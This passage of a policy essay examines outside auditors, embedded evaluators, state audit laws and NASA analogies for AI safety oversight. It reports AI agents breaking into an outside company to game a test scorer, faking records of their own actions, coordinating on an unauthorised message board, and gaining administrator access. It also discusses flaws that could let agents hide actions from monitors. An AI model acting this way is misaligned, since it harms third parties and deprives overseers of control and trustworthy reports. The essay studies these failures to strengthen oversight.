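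He concedes that this would slow decisions and divert resources from useful products. American courts have become less willing to let officials operate outside the president's control, for similar reasons. Someone who can't easily be dismissed may block a harmless release as well as a dangerous one, and the company would have trouble correcting the mistake.

A more basic difficulty is that a company's directors could withdraw any protection they granted, whereas Congress wrote the protections of federal agencies into law. New directors could do the same after a crisis like OpenAI's. Protecting the people in a post also doesn't ensure that the post is filled, as the empty seats on the nuclear weapons safety board show.

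## Outside auditors, evaluators and investigators for AI companies

A company's directors can withdraw any protection they give its safety staff, so many critics want people outside the company to check its work too. Investigators reconstruct what happened in an incident. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. Auditors check whether a company has kept to its own safety rules. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028. The table gives one example of each type of outside check.

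| | Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | METR's evaluators inside Anthropic | Annual audits in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsiders | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer |
| Who pays them | They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models | METR takes no fee for such reviews | The developer |
| What they can see | Records and staff, but they could not run the main model | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | What the law's access rules require |
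| What the public can read | Their report, after OpenAI's redactions | METR's reports, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | A summary, and a copy that the developer has redacted |
| What follows from a bad finding | OpenAI decides | Anthropic decides | The developer decides, but the state can fine it for breaking the law |

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents were responsible. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. OpenAI (2026) promised in July that the two organisations would publish the terms of their work along with their findings.

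METR and Redwood published a joint report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid what they were doing. Six of them closely matched questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many of its tasks could not be solved in the required way, which pushed the agents towards cheating.

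The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's planned fixes were any good. It also covered nothing after July 13, although agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems for several more days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. The public account of those later days comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

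#### How the investigators got their evidence

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that took part in ways nobody thought to look for. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which they already had.

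They then tested whether anything important was still missing from their records. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, so the investigators picked 100 of its messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The original plan allowed the investigators two days, so they could make this sensible check only because OpenAI kept cooperating.

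The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and search its training data. At OpenAI they could do neither, because the company had blocked access to the model that did most of the hacking, and that model's training was outside the agreed scope.

The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

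#### Where the two reports differ

The reports rarely contradict each other because they mostly cover different things. In its report, OpenAI describes the events before and after the attack and admits that it took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The independent firms concentrated on what the agents did and why.

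METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that their answers would pass as legitimate solutions. Press accounts had treated the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, and some people thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. But METR and Redwood found that the agents could already generate the answers within hours of finding each other. Some agents also experimented with faking the records of their own actions. This is more worrying than stealing answers, because a model that can fool a scorer might also fool a safety test.

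Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company gave the agents. The outsiders partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions allowed only one method for each task and warned that any other would fail, so the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

The outsiders did not see OpenAI's account before it was published, and checking it was not part of their job. Publishing on the same day may have made it look as though they had confirmed it.

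OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report except the basic terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They stood by those conclusions, but acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgment in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. Investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism.

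### Embedded evaluators

METR had examined AI companies before the break-in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR could publish this judgment but could not make Anthropic change anything.

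In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly pledged to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

However, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as October 5, both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted the right to redact confidential information, but not to approve whole reports.

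The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Watching the evaluators would protect secrets, but it might discourage staff from telling them about a problem.

#### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

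On October 15, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can redact such material from their reports but cannot veto their findings, and the METR employees can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

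METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level will see less but can publish without permission. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A company can reasonably want to try out a new evaluator first, but readers should know that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavorable review.

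#### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI had already tried something similar. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers found several, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

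OpenAI also fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said his former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and embedded evaluators are much less useful if employees avoid them.

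On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
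- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are fairly strong. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

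The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators are at OpenAI for a short time, cannot read its internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three fired employees also thought the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. OpenAI called this a first phase and has discussed broader work with METR and Transluce. So far, Anthropic has come closer to letting outsiders see what an employee sees.

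### The Illinois audit law

Illinois passed the first US law that requires AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law, Senate Bill 315, applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier safety framework and hire an independent auditor to check whether it follows the framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the first audits are due in 2028, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

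According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the audit must also assess the developer's "internal controls", including whether the developer has properly empowered the senior staff responsible for its framework. At Anthropic, an auditor could ask whether the responsible scaling officer has ever refused a release, and what happened next. The answers would be more useful than another description of the officer's duties.

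The developer then redacts the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It publishes the redacted version with a summary and sends a copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, so the officials who enforce the law get a report that the developer has already edited. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterward. An investigator might therefore be able to obtain the full text later.

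A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the public embarrassment of a bad audit would probably matter more than the fine.

An annual audit is also slow. If a model switched off its monitoring software in a test a week before release, the auditor might not arrive for months. The audit could still reveal that managers had ignored the test, and that prospect might make them more careful.

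### Licensed verifiers and the White House accord

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt more with who does the checking. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. SB 813 would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it could also lead them to look for the least demanding certifier.

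The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would license "independent verification organizations". *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) supports the proposal. It is by Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who had talked with Anthropic about its trust. They say the verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. This is a harder test than Illinois's, which a company could pass by faithfully following a bad framework.

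They argue that the public knows about the recent break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is not quite true of the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face detected and announced before OpenAI knew who was responsible. The claim fits Anthropic's case better. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, and it found out months later when it searched its own records.

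The largest developers also support some outside checks. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to use external evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, proposes annual audits and would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation certify assessors. The center would also test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and a developer could release a model if the center missed its deadline. In return for these rules, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Illinois already accepts equivalent federal requirements in place of its own audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

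President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that encouraged companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling this commitment. A signatory faces no legal penalty if it hires a friendly auditor or gives a good one very little access.

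### A government project with a binding board

None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a release. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a different situation, in which the US government takes control of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all mental tasks). She takes no position on whether the government should do this.

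Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the project's main decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions. Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of worrying abilities. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. Someone who objected to a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously.

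Unlike a company's directors, the project's leaders could not take the board's power away. But the government would both build the technology and judge its safety, as the Department of Energy and its predecessors did for four decades at the nuclear weapons plants. A president in a race with another country might appoint experts who were unlikely to refuse. The board would also depend on the technical teams to recognise and report dangerous abilities.

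### Objections to outside oversight

#### Auditors who depend on the companies

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract by 30 percentage points. The harsh report would cost the auditor $3 million on average. If the auditor approves a company with a hidden fault, there might be a 5 percent chance that an accident exposes the mistake and costs the auditor $40 million in other business, or $2 million on average. With these invented numbers, the auditor would lose less on average by being lenient. A contract that the developer could not cancel for five years would change the result, and so might a license that the auditor could lose.

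METR avoids part of this problem by taking no fees, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Charities and donors have to cover its other costs, and their money may not be enough if every large developer needs permanent evaluators. METR also depends on companies for access, so refusing their money does not make it fully independent.

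#### Too few experts

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Another security specialist in the same article called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both could be right, because six people can find serious problems without being able to show that there are no others.

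The same few organisations do much of the outside auditing, evaluation and investigation. METR works inside Anthropic, is starting an assessment at OpenAI and investigated the Hugging Face attack. If its methods miss a type of problem, that problem could go unnoticed at several companies.

Freedman and Hadfield reply that evaluators, security companies and audit firms already have the necessary expertise, and that a legal requirement would create a market for more. OpenAI suggests using AI to help with assessments. The Hugging Face investigation shows that this can save a great deal of time, but that people still have to check the AI's work.

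#### Secrecy

To judge a risk, an outsider may need information that a company considers a trade secret. For instance, details of how OpenAI trained a model could explain why the model learned to cheat, but they could also help a competitor. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping such details from rivals and foreign governments.

METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions is a reasonable compromise, because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether METR thinks it matters. It works less well if the evaluator worries about not being invited back. Giving a regulator the full report would be safer, but Illinois did not choose that option.

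#### No agreed standard

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that apply to every company, but AI developers largely write their own rules. A single revision can change a developer's framework substantially, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in its 2026 rewrite. A company could weaken its framework in 2027 and pass its first Illinois audit in 2028. The auditor would report that the company had followed the new rules, and many readers would take this to mean that its models were safe.

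OpenAI proposes that the federal center develop common standards. That will take time, and researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the most serious risks. METR's review in May suggests that outsiders can do useful work in the meantime. METR did not need a pass mark to assess whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. But another competent reviewer might have reached a different answer, and a state would find it hard to fine a company over a disagreement between experts.

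## Whether NASA's experience carries over to AI companies

Supporters of stronger checks on AI companies often cite NASA, usually because of the Challenger accident of 1986. They say less about the change NASA made after Columbia broke up in 2003, which gave people outside the shuttle program power over safety requirements. Several recommend much the same arrangement for AI companies without looking at how it worked at NASA.

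### Published comparisons

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with NASA before Challenger, the nuclear industry before the Three Mile Island accident, and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. "Normalization of deviance" is Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of damage that she described in the shuttle program. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship.

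They never discuss Columbia. NASA reorganised its safety offices after Challenger, but it tried a version of the remedy they propose only after losing another crew 17 years later. They admit that the signs of drift they see at AI companies could equally be signs of learning. They suggest telling the two apart by checking whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety information or to competition. Anthropic has done both. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests, and in 2026 it made its promises to delay depend on its competitors.

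An online essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, presents Apollo as the example to follow and Challenger as the warning, but it gets some of the history wrong. When the lunar lander was late in 1968, NASA changed the order of the flights and sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any astronaut had flown the lander. The essay claims that Apollo skipped no step and that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule. The Soviets flew no crews for 18 months after a cosmonaut died in 1967, nearly as long as NASA's pause after the Apollo 1 fire, yet the essay claims that they kept going after their failures. NASA also had no central safety office when the fire broke out, although the essay describes independent checking as part of Apollo's structure.

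*Reflections on safety* recommends the Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, as a model for AI developers. It blames the 1968 loss of the submarine Scorpion on the Navy's failure to certify it under SUBSAFE. Scorpion was not certified, but the Navy never established why it sank.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the poll that Mission Control takes before a launch, in which any controller can call a hold and "one no is enough." That may be true of a controller who sees a fault during the countdown. But managers usually decide about known risks earlier, and engineers who said no the night before Challenger's launch were overruled.

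### The argument in four premises

These writers share an argument that is easier to test in parts:

1. People responsible for schedule and revenue judge safety exceptions too leniently.
2. An authority with separate funding and reporting judges them better.
3. Such an authority works only if it owns written requirements and has its own expertise.
4. An AI company can supply those conditions.

#### Whether managers are too lenient

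At NASA, the evidence for the first premise is strong. The shuttle's loss rate was far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called both the shuttle program's managers and its engineers "clearly overconfident" in the events before the accident.

AI companies have at least as much reason to be lenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale needs products to sell. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft its safety framework, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when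 it needs to, and it did both in 2026.

The premise is plausible for AI companies, but most of the direct evidence comes from former employees. Nobody outside these companies has a list of the exceptions their managers have granted, so outsiders can't tell how many were mistakes.

#### Whether a separate authority judges better

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety openly opposed the launch of STS-121 in 2006, which suggests that separate officials find it easier to object. But *When Principles Erode* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, finds schedule pressure and gaps in testing in the 2024 Starliner mishap, as in Challenger and Columbia. By 2024, NASA had had technical authorities for almost twenty years.

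Separate people can also make the same mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written by independent teams still tended to fail on the same inputs. AI companies could face a new version of this problem if they use a model to check itself. The Apollo essay reports that Anthropic, short of time, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing that same model. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests in this way.

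Separation therefore seems to make people freer to object without improving their judgment, and a weak reviewer could even do harm if engineers took less care because they had one. There was no similar agency without technical authorities to compare NASA with, so nobody can tell from its record how many bad decisions the authorities prevented.

#### Requirements and expertise

NASA's own failures support the third premise, notably its safety office's faulty foam estimate in 2002 and the agency's thin knowledge of Starliner.

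According to NASA (2013), program leaders decide what a mission should achieve, while the rest of the agency uses "years of lessons learned" to decide which technical requirements apply. AI companies have few years of lessons to draw on. An authority also has to know why a requirement exists before it can judge an exception, and even a long list of requirements can mislead people. The Columbia board found that shuttle staff had deferred to cumbersome regulations instead of the fundamentals of safety.

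Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models by building them, so most of the expertise is inside the companies. That favours an authority inside the company, which can recruit from the teams that train the models. An outside body would be more independent but would find it harder to hire people who understood the models.

#### What an AI company can supply

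A company could give a safety officer a protected budget, a fixed term and direct access to test results without waiting for a new law. Few companies had done much of this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies, and seven got zero on involving internal auditors. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25 percent on having a board committee responsible for AI risk. The scores measure written commitments, so they may underrate a company with good unpublished arrangements and overrate one that ignores its own rules.

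A willing company can meet the conditions, but it is harder to make such arrangements last. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the companies pay into a common fund for their supervisors, and that a contract give an outsider the power to stop work. They concede that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, and that lasting oversight needs a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision records they recommend.

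### Objections and replies

#### Few standards to enforce

AI has few settled requirements that anyone could waive. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules depended on measurement methods, thresholds and assessment organisations that mostly do not exist yet. Barkett and colleagues add that an engineer can measure O-ring erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

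But a frontier safety framework is already a written requirement. If a company's framework demands a certain level of protection before release, someone can check whether the model has it, and someone has to decide what to do if it doesn't, even if the rest of the industry hasn't agreed on that level. The company might lower the level later, so whoever holds this authority would also need a say over changes to the framework.

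Clear standards do not remove the need for an independent judge either. The shuttle's rule against debris was very clear, but the shuttle program broke it and excused its own violations.

#### Too little time to check

The Apollo essay says AI companies release models weeks apart and typically give outside evaluators only days. A panel that meets quarterly, as NASA's does, could miss several models between meetings. The essay proposes a minimum of 60 business days for outside evaluation.

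If each review took 12 weeks and a company finished a model every six weeks, two models would be under review at any time. With two teams of reviewers, the company could still release a model every six weeks, though each would come out 12 weeks later than it would have without review. The delay would cost money, and the second team might be hard to find.

An authority inside the company can work faster because it can follow a model from the start of training, but being inside does not guarantee speed. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 and did not understand its significance until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, so that outsiders can see whether checking is falling behind.

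#### Rivals who keep going

Rosenbacke and colleagues share Anthropic's worry that a company pausing alone would fall behind without making the world safer. NASA had less of this problem, because by 2003 it did not lose customers to a competitor when it delayed a shuttle launch.

How much a rival's release matters depends on the danger. Holding back a model that can teach amateurs to make a weapon achieves little if a rival is about to release a similar one. But if the fault is specific to one model, such as a tendency to switch off its monitoring software, fixing it removes that danger even if the rival releases its own model. For dangers that rival models share, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest stops that take effect only after a set number of companies have signed up. A national law could bind every company in the country, but not their foreign rivals.

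#### Shareholders, Congress and the person at the top

NASA answers to Congress, while an AI company answers to shareholders who want a return. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that Congress could oversee AI labs more rigorously than venture capital has, and counts spaceflight among the successes of public institutions. Counting spaceflight as a success is selective, because the Columbia board held Congress and the White House partly responsible for the pressure on the shuttle program. Congress can, however, demand answers in public, which gives it one clear advantage over investors.

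NASA's administrator can also overrule the agency's safety officials, and the chief executive can do the same at most AI companies. Both Barkett et al. and Rosenbacke et al. want to change this arrangement, but NASA has never changed it. Under a weaker rule, the chief executive could overrule a safety official's refusal only by signing a public explanation. The company could still correct an unreasonable official, and the rule would go further than what most AI companies have promised.

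#### Culture

Robinson thinks AI companies need a change of culture more than specific rules or laws. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he wants them to learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation. He may be right that rules achieve little when people don't believe in them. But a careful culture can fade quickly, and an account on NASA's website describes the "shocking swiftness" with which the agency lost the lessons of Challenger. A written power to refuse at least remains after the people who remember the accident have retired.

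### A failed safeguard two weeks before release

In a hypothetical case, a company's framework requires its safeguards to block 99 percent of test requests for help with attacks on power grids. Two weeks before release, a new model's safeguards block only 96 percent, so four times as many requests get through as the framework allows. Fixing the safeguards would take six weeks. The head of product asks for an exception, arguing that the previous model also fell slightly short and nobody has reported any harm.

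Granting it might be reasonable, since somebody may have chosen 99 percent only because it was a round number, and the answers that get through may contain nothing beyond what is in a textbook. But one of those answers could also let an amateur black out a city. The table shows who would deal with the question under four arrangements.

| | Who learns of the failure | Who can stop the release | Who can reverse that decision | What the public sees |
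|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside adviser | Company staff; the adviser only if someone passes it on | The chief executive | The chief executive | The adviser's letter, if the contract allows it |
| Officer under the chief executive | The officer, from the testers | The officer or the chief executive | The chief executive | Nothing, unless the company must publish refusals |
| Board committee with a veto | The committee, if staff report it | The committee or the chief executive | The committee, or new directors | Perhaps only a late release |
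| Outside licensing body | The body, from results the company must submit | The body, by withholding the license | The body, a court or the legislature | A decision with reasons, after redactions |

If an adviser meets the company every 13 weeks, there is only about a 15 percent chance that a scheduled meeting falls in the two weeks that matter. Someone could call the adviser sooner, but the head of product is probably not the person with the most reason to do so.

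The officer would learn the result within hours and could ask the testers which requests got through. This arrangement is the most likely to produce a sensible answer in time, but it is also the easiest to undo, because the chief executive could overrule the officer the same evening. If the company had to publish the override, the chief executive would at least have to explain why it was releasing the model in breach of its own rule.

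OpenAI's safety committee can halt releases, according to Fortune (2025), which is close to the third arrangement. Just Security points out that the committee's decisions are not public. The chief executive can't override a veto of this kind, but the directors have to know about the failure to use it. The head of product might argue that the test was faulty and have it repeated with easier requests until the score reached 99 percent, and the committee would then see a pass. Sending every raw result to the committee would make this harder.

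A licensing body would put the burden of proof on the company. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to borrow this principle from nuclear regulation and require developers to show that certain risks are below fixed limits. Nobody inside the company could then grant the exception. Even a harmless exception would probably delay the release, because the body would need time to study it. The body would also have to control the 99 percent requirement, or the company could lower it to 95 and apply again.

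Current US laws on "licensed" verifiers do not create such a body. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*), but no developer has to use the verifiers that the state approves. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. An assessment might find the failed safeguard, but quite possibly months after the release.

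All four arrangements would also miss some dangers if they covered only releases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when nobody was seeking approval for a release, and the Apollo 1 crew died in a rehearsal that nobody had classed as hazardous. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore also let their supervisor stop very large training runs and prevent AI agents from working outside a sealed test environment.
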